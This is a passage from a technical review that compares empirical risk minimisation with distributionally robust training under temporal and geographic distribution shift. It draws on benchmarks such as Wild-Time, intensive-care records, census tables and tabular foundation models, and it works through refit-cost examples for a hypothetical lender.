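The robust model scored lower than ERM on five of the six tasks, both on average and in the worst period. Its deficit was about as large in the worst period as on average, although robust training would be expected to do best in the worst period. The results show no sign of the reversal that Duchi and Namkoong saw in their simulation, but that reversal was in hinge loss, and the benchmark measures accuracy.

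None of the other 11 methods consistently beat ERM either. For example, averaging a network's weights over the course of training gave the highest accuracy on Yearbook, 84.3%, but a lower AUC than ERM on mortality.

### Random seeds, training order and window boundaries

Most of the gaps in the table are too small to trust. Yao and colleagues ran each method three times with different random seeds. On mortality, the standard deviation between runs was 9.0 points for ERM and 4.7 for the robust model, so the robust model's lead of 4.0 points could easily be due to chance. ERM's lead of 2.4 points on Yearbook could easily be due to chance too, since its runs had a standard deviation of 6.2. The leads on readmission and HuffPost are also uncertain. ERM's lead is much larger than the spread only on the satellite images (10.2 points) and arXiv (6.9 points), where the standard deviation was below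 one point for both methods.

The robust objective may not have caused even these two gaps, because the training procedures also differed. Yao and colleagues trained ERM on all past years at once but trained the robust model incrementally, one period after another. Their benchmark includes plain fine-tuning, which is also incremental but has no robust objective. On the satellite images, fine-tuning reached 44.2%, close to the robust model's 43.9%. Incremental training could therefore explain nearly all of the robust model's deficit there.

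On arXiv, fine-tuning reached 50.3% and beat ERM, probably because its training ends on the most recent papers. The robust model scored well below both, even though fine-tuning is also incremental. Incremental training alone therefore doesn't explain the robust model's low score, which makes this result the benchmark's clearest evidence against robust training.

The results also depend on the choice of windows. When Yao and colleagues used separate windows instead of overlapping ones, the robust model's accuracy on the satellite images rose from 43.9% to 48.7%. In the worst year it rose from 36.6% to 45.5%, almost level with ERM. The same change lowered its accuracy on arXiv from 39.1% to 36.1%. On Yearbook, shortening the windows from five years to four lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. An analyst would have to choose the windows without data from the later years, so the best result for each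 task overstates what robust training would achieve in practice.

Robust training also seems to need more data. Yao and colleagues repeated the comparison, training on 30% of each period's examples instead of 90%. On later Yearbook portraits, ERM's accuracy fell by about two points, to 77.1%, while the robust model's fell from 77.1% to 60.5%, with large differences between runs.

### Intensive-care records from 2008 to 2019

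A clinical study from the same year gives a fairer comparison, because ERM and the robust methods learned from the same patients without going through the years in order. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, used the hospital database behind the benchmark's readmission and mortality tasks, but only its intensive-care patients. Four hours after admission, neural networks predicted four outcomes:

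- death in hospital within a week,
- a stay of more than three further days,
- sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, within a week,
- the start of invasive ventilation within a day.

The database gives dates only as three-year groups, to protect patients' privacy. Guo and colleagues trained on 2008–2016 and tested on 2017–2019. They compared ERM with robust training over the year groups and with four methods that look for patterns common to all the groups. Three of these also had versions that used unlabelled patients from the test years. They trained 20 networks for each method and outcome, compared with three runs in *Wild-Time*.

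No method was reliably better than ERM. The largest difference in AUC was 0.050, and some of the statistically significant differences favoured ERM while others favoured the alternatives. When Guo and colleagues tuned the methods on patients from 2014–2016, they mostly selected settings so weak that training hardly differed from ERM. Stronger settings didn't help. Holland's experiments on image datasets had a similar outcome.

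Newer data made a larger difference. Adding patients from 2011–2016 to those from 2008–2010 raised ERM's AUC in 2017–2019 by up to 0.049. ERM networks trained on patients from 2017–2019 were better still, by up to 0.071, although not for every outcome. These networks could not have been trained by the start of 2017, so they only show how much room for improvement was left.

Sepsis prediction had the largest drop over time, 0.090 in AUC for networks trained on data from 2008–2010. Guo and colleagues illustrated the effect on decisions using 100 typical patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, with an alert whenever the predicted risk exceeds 10%.

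| Training data | Test years | False alarms among 89 patients | Missed cases among 11 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 25 | 4 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 32 | 5 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 29 | 3 |
| 2008–2016, with adversarial learning | 2017–2019 | 28 | 3 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 23 | 4 |

Adversarial learning, one of the four methods, trains the network to form internal features that don't reveal which period a patient comes from. The version in the table also used 1,500 unlabelled patients from the test years. It produced one fewer false alarm per 100 patients than ERM trained on the same labelled data. Using the old model instead of updating it led to three more false alarms and two more missed cases.

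AUC fell by at most 0.090 for each of the four outcomes, yet ERM's mortality AUC in *Wild-Time* fell by twice as much, at the same hospital and over the same years. Different inputs may explain the gap. The *Wild-Time* model used only diagnosis and treatment codes, so a change in how staff recorded them could look like a change in the patients. Guo and colleagues also used laboratory results, prescriptions and bedside measurements.

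Models already in use have had similar problems. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* cites Epic's widely used sepsis model, which was developed on data from 2013–2015. At Michigan Medicine in 2018–2019, the model performed worse than expected and produced many false alerts. The change of hospital may have contributed, as well as the passage of time.

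### A rerun with a moving cutoff

In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) repeated the comparison on the four benchmark tasks that don't use hospital records. They moved the training cutoff forward one period at a time, instead of using a single split, and tested each model on the years that followed, up to ten for Yearbook and three for HuffPost. They ran every experiment five times.

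The table gives average accuracy over the following years, then accuracy in the worst of those years, both in percent. The "latest model" starts from the previous period's model and trains only on the newest data.

| Method | Yearbook | HuffPost | arXiv | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on all past data | 92.1 / 86.7 | 69.4 / 66.5 | 42.8 / 38.1 | 32.8 / 27.8 |
| Robust over periods | 86.4 / 79.8 | 67.6 / 64.6 | 40.6 / 35.4 | 30.8 / 26.1 |
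| Latest model | 92.6 / 86.9 | 70.6 / 67.7 | 47.3 / 43.0 | 32.3 / 28.0 |

ERM beat robust training on every task and both measures, by 1.7 to 6.9 points. Results varied so little between runs that chance is unlikely to explain the differences, which makes this stronger evidence for ERM than the original benchmark. On the satellite images, the gap in average accuracy was 2.0 points, compared with 10.2 before. That fits the suspicion that incremental training caused most of the earlier gap, although the cutoffs also differed.

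The latest model was about as good as ERM on Yearbook and the satellite images, slightly better on HuffPost, and 4.5 points better on arXiv. Research topics and their vocabulary change quickly, so old paper titles can mislead a model, whereas a portrait from ten years earlier is still useful.

Madaan and colleagues also tried to anticipate the drift by extrapolating the change in a network's weights between the last two periods. This gave 81.8% on Yearbook, about 11 points below the latest model. In a separate test on news summaries, the best size for such a step was often below one and sometimes negative, which means a step backwards. Extrapolation did work in a simulated linear regression whose true coefficients moved along a smooth curve. But in a deep network, very different weights can produce the same predictions, so changes in the weights are a poor guide to how the rule is changing.

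Another of their methods multiplies all the weights of the latest model by a number slightly below one. For a small language model, a factor of 0.957 reduced perplexity, a measure of loss, on later news text. On the four classification tasks, the best factor was always 1, so shrinking the weights didn't improve accuracy. This resembles the result for the rotating boundary, although rescaling every layer of a deep network can also change its decision boundary.

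### Temporal drift matrices

A single split shows how a model performs after one particular date. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, organise the results for many dates in a temporal drift matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the performance in period j of a model trained on all data up to period i. Suppose three models give these accuracies, in percent:

| Trained through | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
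|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Period 2 | 89 | 92 | 84 |
| Period 3 | 88 | 91 | 94 |

The in-distribution score is the average of the diagonal, 92%. The future score is the average of the entries to the right of the diagonal (80, 70 and 84), which is 78%. The decay is the difference, 14 points. Entries to the left of the diagonal show whether a model still works on earlier periods.

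Holzinger and Colletti used these matrices to compare network architectures on portraits, product reviews and research papers. They included frozen pretrained encoders, which are networks trained earlier on a large outside collection. The encoder's weights stay fixed, and only a small classifier on top learns the new task. They didn't test robust training, but they measured the trade-off between in-distribution performance and performance under shift over many years.

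The convolutional networks, which detect small patterns anywhere in an image, had the highest in-distribution accuracy on Yearbook, a set of portraits from 1905 to 2013. Their accuracy also decayed almost twice as fast as that of the steadiest models. The last column below adds a calculation of how much of each model's advantage over guessing (50%) disappeared.

| Model | In-distribution (%) | Future (%) | Decay (points) | Advantage over guessing lost |
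|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 32% |
| ConvNeXt-S, frozen | 79.8 | 70.6 | 9.2 | 31% |
| CLIP-B32, frozen | 73.2 | 64.1 | 9.1 | 39% |
| Small plain network | 69.4 | 62.3 | 7.1 | 37% |
| DINOv3-S, frozen | 65.8 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 50% |

Holzinger and Colletti attribute the pattern to the features each model relies on. Convolutional networks pick up sharp details that separate the classes well in one period but are the first to change. For example, one convolutional network focused more narrowly on the eyes when its training data ran to 1970 instead of 1950. The frozen encoders rely on coarser features that last longer.

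The convolutional network decays faster but is still the best choice in the table at both dates, and its future accuracy is 8 points above that of the best frozen encoder. Measuring decay in points also favours weak models, because a model that starts at 66% accuracy can lose only 16 points before it is guessing. The convolutional network lost about a third of its advantage over guessing, while DINOv3-S lost half.

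How the model families rank by decay also depends on the training cutoff. For models trained through 1944, the frozen encoders lost 21.4 points on average and the convolutional networks lost 16.7. For models trained through 1978, both families were more accurate on later portraits than on those from 1978 itself. The 1978 portraits were evidently difficult, and testing with that cutoff alone would have made accuracy appear to improve over time.

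Holzinger and Colletti also plot accuracy against the number of years since training. The curves of the different model families cross at long gaps, where every model's accuracy is close to chance. But only models with very early cutoffs can be tested at such long gaps, and these had few portraits to learn from. Those trained through 1905 averaged between 45% and 51% on later years, so they had hardly learned the task. The crossing is therefore weak evidence that accurate models eventually fall behind.

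### Reviews, research papers and pretraining

The product reviews provide a better example of a reversal. The models predicted star ratings from text, and Holzinger and Colletti measured squared error with equal weight on each of the five ratings. Among models trained only on reviews from the first half of 2014, a small recurrent network, which reads a review in order, had an in-distribution error of 0.79, and a large network that ignores word order had 0.84. On later reviews, the recurrent network's error rose to 1.07 and the other's to 0.97, so choosing the model with the lower error in 2014 would have led to a higher error later.

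With training data up to the first half of 2017, the recurrent network had lower error both in-distribution (0.64 against 0.72) and on later data (0.77 against 0.81). This cutoff gave it more training data and left fewer later years to test on, and we can't tell which change removed the reversal. Averaged over all cutoffs, the frozen encoder DeBERTa-v3 had the smallest decay, 0.043, but its future error was 0.85. The best model, a small transformer, had a future error of 0.78 and a decay of 0.090.

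Architecture made little difference among the four model families trained to assign research papers to seven subjects from their titles and abstracts. All four had in-distribution AUCs between 97.2% and 98.1% and lost about three points on papers from later years. Two frozen encoders lost more than twice as much, so freezing a pretrained encoder doesn't guarantee slower decay.

The pretrained encoders also had an advantage that a real forecaster would lack. All the text models used language representations learned from large text collections, which Holzinger and Colletti note already contained the vocabulary of the later papers. A model "trained through 2005" was therefore indirectly trained on language from after 2005. A fair test would require pretraining text that stops at the same date as the labelled data.

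The families also differ in size, and on Yearbook the smallest networks in three families decayed less than their larger versions. Some of the apparent effect of architecture may therefore come from the number of parameters. Still, the choice of network can matter as much as the choice of training method. On *Wild-Time*'s satellite images, ERM reached 48.0% on later years with a small network and 54.1% with the network Yao and colleagues used for their main results. That 6-point difference is three times the gap between ERM and robust training in Madaan and colleagues' rerun.

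## Census and other tabular data

The *Wild-Time* tasks mix concept drift with covariate shift. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measures the two separately on tabular data, meaning records in rows and columns, such as a lender's files.

Three of the study's five datasets come from the American Community Survey, run by the US Census Bureau. The models predict whether a person earns at least $50,000, has the same address as a year ago, or has public health insurance. The other two datasets concern the severity of traffic accidents and whether a taxi ride takes more than 30 minutes. The study trained most models on data from one state or city and tested them on data from others. It trained some on 2010 data and tested them on data from 2014, 2017 and 2021. It compared 22 methods in over 86,000 configurations, each a method with particular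 settings. A revision from November 2024, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, keeps the five datasets and reports on 60,000 configurations.

### Splitting a drop in performance

To split a drop, Liu and colleagues used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). Take a fixed model, an old distribution P and a new distribution Q. Let R_P(x) be the model's expected loss on input x under the old relation between inputs and labels, and R_Q(x) its expected loss under the new one. Comparing the two fairly requires a common set of inputs. The method uses a shared distribution S, whose density is proportional to

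$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

where p and q are the old and new densities of the inputs. This is high only for inputs that are common in both. The increase in loss then has three parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{inputs}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{relation}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{inputs}}.$$

Suppose a lender's old applicants were 75% salaried and 25% self-employed, and its new applicants are 25% salaried and 75% self-employed. The model's error rate stays at 10% on salaried applicants but rises from 20% to 40% on self-employed ones, so the overall error rate rises from 12.5% to 32.5%. On the shared distribution, which is half salaried and half self-employed, the error rate rises from 15% to 25%. The changed relation therefore accounts for 10 of the 20 points of increase, and the changed inputs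 account for the other 10.

The split depends on the choice of S. The changed relation would account for only 5 points if we compared the two relations on the old mix of applicants, and 15 if we used the new mix. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that the choice rarely affects the broad conclusions in practice, but we can't tell from a share near 50% which cause is larger.

Nobody has a sample from S, so the analyst trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and uses its probabilities to reweight both samples. The calculation also needs labels from the new distribution, so it can explain a drop only after it has occurred.

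### Changes between places and changes between years

The table shows one change from each of the study's seven main settings. The drops are for XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Such tree ensembles are a standard choice for tabular data. The last column gives R² across all 22 methods, which is the share of the variation in accuracy after the change that is explained by a straight-line fit to accuracy before the change.

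| Task and change | Drop (points) | Share due to changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Insurance, New York State, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
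| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last change artificially by altering the mix of ages, because the natural changes gave them too few clear cases of covariate shift.

The tutorial *Modeling and Exploiting Data Heterogeneity under Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) attributed 80% of "169 source-target pairs with significant performance degradation" mainly to a changed relation. However, the paper's appendix shows that the 169 pairs are all those in the main settings, including pairs with small drops. The changed relation caused more than half of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs with drops above 8 points. The 80% figure is about right for the wider benchmark of 22 settings, where the published counts add up to about 280 of 350 pairs with drops above 5 points.

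Nearly all of these pairs compare places, so the 80% figure doesn't show that concept drift usually dominates over time. Covariate shift was the main cause in all four comparisons between years with a drop above 5 points, but those cover a single task in two states, which is too little to establish a general pattern.

### Two correct answers for the same input

Liu and colleagues suspect that the relation between features and labels changes so often in tabular data because the tables omit relevant features. Unlike a photograph, a row of census data usually lacks some of the information needed to label it.

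The tutorial gives the example of rent, which averages $3,075 a month for a one-bedroom flat in Manhattan and $1,050 in Pittsburgh. A model that knows the number of bedrooms but not the city has to predict the same rent for both. The prediction with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, about $2,060, which is wrong by about $1,000 in each city. Neither more data from the two cities nor a more flexible model would reduce this error. The same problem arises if the two rents come from different years, but a model refitted on the latest year has to match only one of them.

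In the income task, about 41% of the Californians in the data earn at least $50,000, compared with 11% of the Puerto Ricans. Always predicting "less than $50,000" would therefore be right for 89% of the Puerto Ricans. None of the 22 methods trained on the California data exceeded 74% accuracy in Puerto Rico.

One missing feature may be language, since Puerto Ricans mainly speak Spanish. When Liu and colleagues added a measure of English proficiency, the drop in accuracy from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. This was a far larger gain than any training method achieved, but accuracy in Puerto Rico was still only about 80%, lower than predicting the same answer for everyone. The same feature did not significantly improve results in South Dakota, so an analyst needs to know what differs in the new place.

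They also fitted one model to each place on the shared distribution and used a shallow decision tree to find where the two models' income predictions differed. The difference was largest among college-educated people in jobs such as management, business and education. Adding 250 labelled Puerto Ricans from this group to the training data improved accuracy more than adding 250 chosen at random. This was a single case study, but it suggests that a lender with a small budget for new labels should spend it where the rule has changed most.

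### Robust training against ERM and tree ensembles

All the robust methods in the study trained a small neural network, so the fair comparison is with the same network trained by ERM. Liu and colleagues tried up to 200 configurations of each method and chose among them by in-distribution accuracy. The table gives percentage accuracy after the change. "Chi-squared" is robust training with k = 2, and logistic regression is a linear model.

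| Change | Network, ERM | Network, chi-squared | Network, CVaR | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California to Puerto Rico | 68.9 | 73.2 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 73.2 |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | 76.4 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| New York to Bogotá | 73.8 | 73.0 | 73.8 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | 66.4 | 60.9 | 61.7 | 70.1 | 66.3 |
| California to Oregon | 63.5 | 64.0 | 64.8 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
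| 2010 to 2017 | 70.5 | 64.2 | 67.5 | 71.6 | 66.7 |
| Younger to older | 81.6 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 81.5 |
| Average | 71.6 | 70.7 | 71.3 | 72.1 | 72.3 |

Chi-squared training beat ERM on the same network in three of the seven cases and lost in four, and its average accuracy was slightly lower. In the one case of change over time, it was 6.3 points behind, but its accuracy there had a standard deviation of 7.6 points across ten runs. The search for the worst-case weights sometimes failed to converge, which may explain some of this instability.

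The robust methods' lead in Hawaii may not be a real success. Chi-squared training with trimming, the DORO method tried on the court records, reached 78.6% there with a standard deviation of 0.0 over ten runs, which suggests that the model gives everyone the same answer. The other robust models scored within 0.3 points of it. In the rotating simulation, robust training with a large radius also tended towards a model that predicts nothing.

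XGBoost had the highest accuracy before the change, averaging 84.6% against 82.0% for logistic regression. After the change, the two were level. Liu and colleagues conclude that tree ensembles do well because they fit the original data better, not because they lose less accuracy when the data change.

In their revision, Liu and colleagues examined the robust methods more closely and found that model type and the choice of settings affect performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius does. The earlier results fit this finding, since switching the robust network from CVaR to chi-squared changed accuracy by an average of 1.1 points, up or down, while switching ERM from the network to XGBoost changed it by 2.2 points.

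Tuning the settings helped most when it was based on data from the new location. On the Puerto Rico task, choosing settings by accuracy on labelled data from Puerto Rico substantially improved both the robust methods and the tree ensembles, whereas choosing them by worst-group accuracy in California made little difference.

### When in-distribution accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

Earlier research on images found that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tend to have higher accuracy under shift, along a nearly straight line. The R² values in the first table measure how closely the tabular results fit such a line. R² was 0.75 and 0.84 in the two cases where changed inputs caused most of the drop in accuracy, but between 0.04 and 0.51 in the five where the relation between inputs and labels changed.

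This makes sense, because under covariate shift the old rule is still correct, so a model that has learned it more accurately should also do better on new inputs. When the rule changes, some of what the better model learned becomes wrong. But the size of that change doesn't determine R² by itself. R² was 0.51 for the taxi rides, where the changed rule caused the whole drop, and only 0.04 for the accidents, where it caused 60% of the drop.

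*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 binary classification tasks and found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy before and after the shift. Well-tuned tree ensembles lost as little as 1.3 points of accuracy when predicting incomes in a new region and as much as 34.5 points when predicting pupils' answers at new schools. They lost 22.6 points when predicting whether borrowers at a different level of risk would repay home-equity loans.

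Their correlation pools all the tasks, and an easy task tends to be easy both before and after a shift. Pooling can therefore produce a high correlation even if in-distribution accuracy is little help in choosing a model for one task. The R² values of Liu and colleagues compare models on the same task, which is closer to the decision a lender faces.

The two studies also seem to disagree about what causes the drops. Gardner and colleagues found larger drops where the share of positive labels had changed more (a correlation of 0.71), and no clear link with concept shift. But a change in that share also changes P(y | x). The odds of earning at least $50,000 in Puerto Rico, for example, are about one-sixth of those in California. The decomposition can count this effect as a change in P(y | x), while Gardner and colleagues would record it as label shift. Some of the disagreement may therefore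 be a matter of definitions.

The label shift methods in TableShift guarded against a range of possible shares of positive labels, and often reduced accuracy both before and after the shift. They didn't have the new share, which would have allowed a simple correction.

No method in TableShift consistently beat the tree ensembles. Robust methods reduced the drop in accuracy after the shift, but mostly by lowering accuracy before it, so a small drop is a poor reason to choose a model.

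### Tabular foundation models

TableShift tests changes between groups, places and institutions, and *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) contrasts it with newer work that splits tabular data by time. One recent approach to such data uses tabular foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many datasets. TabPFN, for example, takes a whole table of labelled records as input and predicts the labels of new records without further training.

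Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, pretrained such a model to account for drift. They generated millions of artificial datasets from structural causal models, systems of equations in which some variables determine others. In each dataset, the strength of some of these links changes over time. A second causal model takes the date as an input and controls the changes, so they follow patterns the network can learn. During pretraining, the network receives labelled records from earlier periods and predicts labels in later ones.

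The model takes a real table with dates, estimates how the rule has been changing and extends that change into the future. This lets it move its decision boundary to where the true one is likely to be, which robust training doesn't attempt. In tests on 18 datasets, 8 artificial and 10 real, its accuracy on later data was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest alternatives, and its AUC was 0.832, compared with 0.786. The alternatives included tree ensembles, ordinary TabPFN and methods from *Wild-Time*. Training and prediction together took 10.9 seconds on average.

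This gain is much larger than any that robust training achieved in the broad comparisons above. It came from extrapolation, which had failed when Madaan and colleagues applied it to a network's weights. But the method is designed for small and medium-sized tables, and it can only extrapolate drift that already shows in past records.

A few labels from the new distribution can take the place of a trend. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, wrote each census record as text, converted the text into embeddings with a language model, and trained a small network on them. They tested it on three prediction tasks, each with 2,550 pairs of training and test states. On the insurance task, updating the network with 32 labelled people from the test state improved its performance by 1.2 points on average, and by 5.4 points on the 500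 hardest pairs. The gain was larger where the relation between features and labels had changed more.

Robust training can also be combined with a foundation model. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) simulated four groups, two of which made up 90% of the training data. On test data with equal numbers from each group, the foundation model TabPFN had an average accuracy of about 66% across the groups, but only about 31% on the worst group. TabPFN predicts by giving more weight to the training records it treats as most relevant. For a typical person in a small group, only 23% of that weight fell on records from the same group, compared with 97% for someone in a large group.

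Kim and colleagues adjusted 0.016% of the model's parameters using robust training over estimated groups, which raised the 23% to 56%. On five tabular benchmarks, the adapted model had a much higher average worst-group accuracy than the original TabPFN and other robust methods that didn't use group labels, while its mean accuracy over the groups stayed competitive. The same kind of adaptation raised average worst-group accuracy in four other tabular foundation models.

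These gains were measured where only the sizes of the groups differ between training and test data. The rule within each group stays the same, so the gains don't show robustness to drift over time.

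## Choosing a model before deployment

Suppose a lender expects the true boundary to turn by 1° a month and must choose between the two classifiers from the exact calculation. One is the ERM classifier, and the other has the same boundary but weights about half as large. If only the error rate matters, the lender can use either, because they make the same mistakes every month. If the hinge loss matters, for instance because the lender offers larger loans to applicants with safer scores, the better choice depends on how long the model will be in use.

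### Break-even at 30 months and at 55

At launch, ERM's mean loss is 0.076 lower than that of the classifier with smaller weights. The gap narrows to 0.066 after 10 months and 0.038 after 20, and closes at about month 30. After that, the classifier with smaller weights has the lower mean loss every month. With one loan a month, ERM's total advantage since launch would peak at 1.45, and numerical integration shows that it would disappear at about month 55. A lender who plans to replace the model within four and a half years should therefore choose ERM.

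Only the angle matters, so faster drift shortens both periods in proportion.

| Drift per month | Smaller weights win the month from | Smaller weights win the average since launch from | Angle after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | month 60 | month 110 | 6° |
| 1° | month 30 | month 55 | 12° |
| 3° | month 10 | month 18 | 36° |
| 5° | month 6 | month 11 | 60° |

Yearly refitting resets the angle. If the boundary turns 1° a month and each refit finds the current boundary, the angle stays below 12° and ERM leads by 0.071 on average. A refit on the last five months of loans starts 2.5° behind, which reduces the lead only to 0.068. Smaller weights do better under yearly refits if the boundary turns faster than about 4.6° a month, or if labels arrive late. With a two-year wait for labels, the angle grows from 26.5° to 38.5° between refits, and smaller weights lead by 0.011.

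For the error rate, refitting is what counts. It averages 12.7% with yearly refits and 22.2% over 55 months without any.

The lender could also start with ERM and multiply its weights by 0.49 at month 30. Over 60 months without refitting, this gives a mean loss of 0.594, compared with 0.630 for ERM and 0.618 for smaller weights throughout. To time the change, though, the lender has to know how fast the boundary is turning.

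### Refit costs and tail loss

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, weigh the cost of refitting against the cost of bad predictions. Let c be the cost of one refit, e the cost of one unit of loss and N the number of predictions per period. With α = c/(eN), the total cost in units of eN is

$$\alpha \times (\text{number of refits}) + \text{sum of the expected losses in each period}.$$

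For a lender with 100 loans a month, α = 1 means that a refit costs as much as 100 units of hinge loss. The table applies this formula to the two classifiers, again assuming that the boundary drifts by 1° a month and that each refit finds the current boundary. It gives the interval between refits that minimises cost, and the resulting cost per month.

| α | ERM, months between refits | ERM, cost | Smaller weights, months between refits | Smaller weights, cost |
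|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 | 0.47 | 16 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.51 | 25 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 40 | 0.71 | 50 | 0.73 |
| 12 | 49 | 0.82 | 61 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 60 | 0.96 | 74 | 0.94 |

ERM is cheaper until α reaches about 12. At that point, the best schedule is to refit it only every four years. Smaller weights are therefore mainly a substitute for refits the lender can't afford.

Regol and colleagues also prove that the best schedule over T periods has at most T − √(α/L) refits, where L is an upper limit on how much a model's loss can change when its training data is one period newer. For the ERM classifier over 24 months, L is about 0.008, so the formula rules out refitting only if α is above 4.3. Direct calculation shows that a single refit halfway through is not worthwhile once α exceeds 0.66. The formula never rules out a worthwhile refit, but it would be too loose to settle the question for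 many lenders.

Future losses are unknown in practice, so Regol and colleagues forecast them with a simple regression on how past models' losses changed over time, and account for the forecast's uncertainty when deciding whether to refit. Their method beat the existing alternatives on seven datasets. Drift detectors, which trigger a refit whenever the data change noticeably, did poorly when refits were expensive because they triggered far too many.

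Counting tail loss quickly shifts the choice towards a model with smaller weights. At launch, ERM's CVaR at level 0.1 is 0.85 higher than that model's. If the lender scores each model by (1 − w) times its mean loss plus w times its CVaR, the model with smaller weights has the better score at launch once w exceeds about 8%, and this threshold falls as the boundary turns. Before counting tail loss, the lender should check that confident mistakes cost more than hesitant ones.

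### Upper limits for three methods

The lender above knows exactly how the boundary will move, but *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) derives upper bounds on the loss after an arbitrary shift. It compares ERM, robust training over a Wasserstein ball, and a newer method called robust satisficing.

Robust satisficing starts from a tolerance ε instead of a radius. The threshold τ is an average training loss ε above the minimum. The method then finds the model with the smallest number k such that the expected loss under any distribution is at most τ plus k times that distribution's distance from the training data.

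Let d be the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions, and let L be the fastest rate at which any candidate model's loss can change as an example moves. The limits apply to the excess loss, which is a model's loss minus the loss of the best model for the new distribution.

| Method | Price of the shift | Price of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | L·d | none |
| Robust training, radius r | L times the part of d beyond r | a penalty Λ that grows with r |
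| Robust satisficing, tolerance ε | k·d, with k at most L | ε |

All three limits also include the difference between the lowest achievable losses before and after the shift, and a sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. The proofs assume that the data and the loss are bounded.

The penalty Λ is how much a shift of size r could raise the loss of the best model for the training distribution, and it is at most L·r. If it equals L·r, robust training's limit is L times the larger of d and r, which is never below ERM's limit. Robust training therefore has a lower limit than ERM only if the best model for the training distribution is less sensitive to shifts than the most sensitive candidate.

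### An example where a small radius changes nothing

Li and colleagues illustrate the limits with a model that is a single number x between 0 and 1. Its loss on a data point z is |1 − xz|. In training z is always 1, and after the shift it is always a, so d = |a − 1|.

ERM chooses x = 1, which has zero training loss. For robust training, the worst-case loss at radius r is

$$(1 - x) + r x = 1 - (1 - r)\,x.$$

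If r is below 1, this falls as x rises, so the best choice is again x = 1. When r is above 1, the best choice jumps to x = 0, which ignores the data. No radius produces a compromise, much as CVaR training with the hinge loss returned either the ERM classifier or nothing. Robust satisficing does produce a compromise, x = 1 − ε. For ε = 0.6, the losses after the shift are as follows.

| New value a | Best possible loss | ERM, and robust training with r < 1 | Robust satisficing, ε = 0.6 |
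|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

Satisficing beats ERM when a is negative or above about 1.43, and does worse in between. An analyst who set a radius of 0.5 would get the ERM model and no extra protection.

The same limits can be applied to the lender's two classifiers if only the inputs move. Robust satisficing then returns the smallest weights whose training loss is within ε of the minimum, and ε = 0.076 gives the classifier with smaller weights. If no candidate has larger weights than ERM's, the shift-related parts of the two limits are 2.06d for ERM and d + 0.076 for satisficing. They are equal at d = 0.072, a distance the boundary reaches somewhere between 3° and 7°. The actual losses don't cross until 30°, so a lender who compared the limits would switch about two years too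 early. (The simulation's inputs are unbounded, so the limits are only a rough guide here.)

### Choosing the radius

When the size of the coming shift is known but its direction isn't, Li and colleagues set the radius of the ball of distributions used in robust training equal to that size. They tested this on a newsvendor stocking two products, using 500 random directions for the change in mean demand. Robust training generally had a lower loss than satisficing, which did worse than ERM overall. The ball contained only normal distributions with shifted means, because an unrestricted ball of this type would have led to the same order as ERM.

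When the direction of the drift was known but its size had to be guessed, satisficing could do better if the guess was far too low. The direction mattered more, though, because both robust methods increased the order for the product with the higher shortage cost. If demand rose mainly for the other product, larger guesses made both methods perform worse than ERM.

Matching the radius to the drift can also lead to choosing the worse model. The lender's boundary turns by 12° in a year, which corresponds to a Wasserstein distance between 0.13 and 0.26. A radius of 0.20 already produces the classifier with smaller weights, although ERM has the lower loss throughout that year. This happens because a radius that covers the drift protects against the worst shift of that size, and a rotation is much less harmful than the worst shift.

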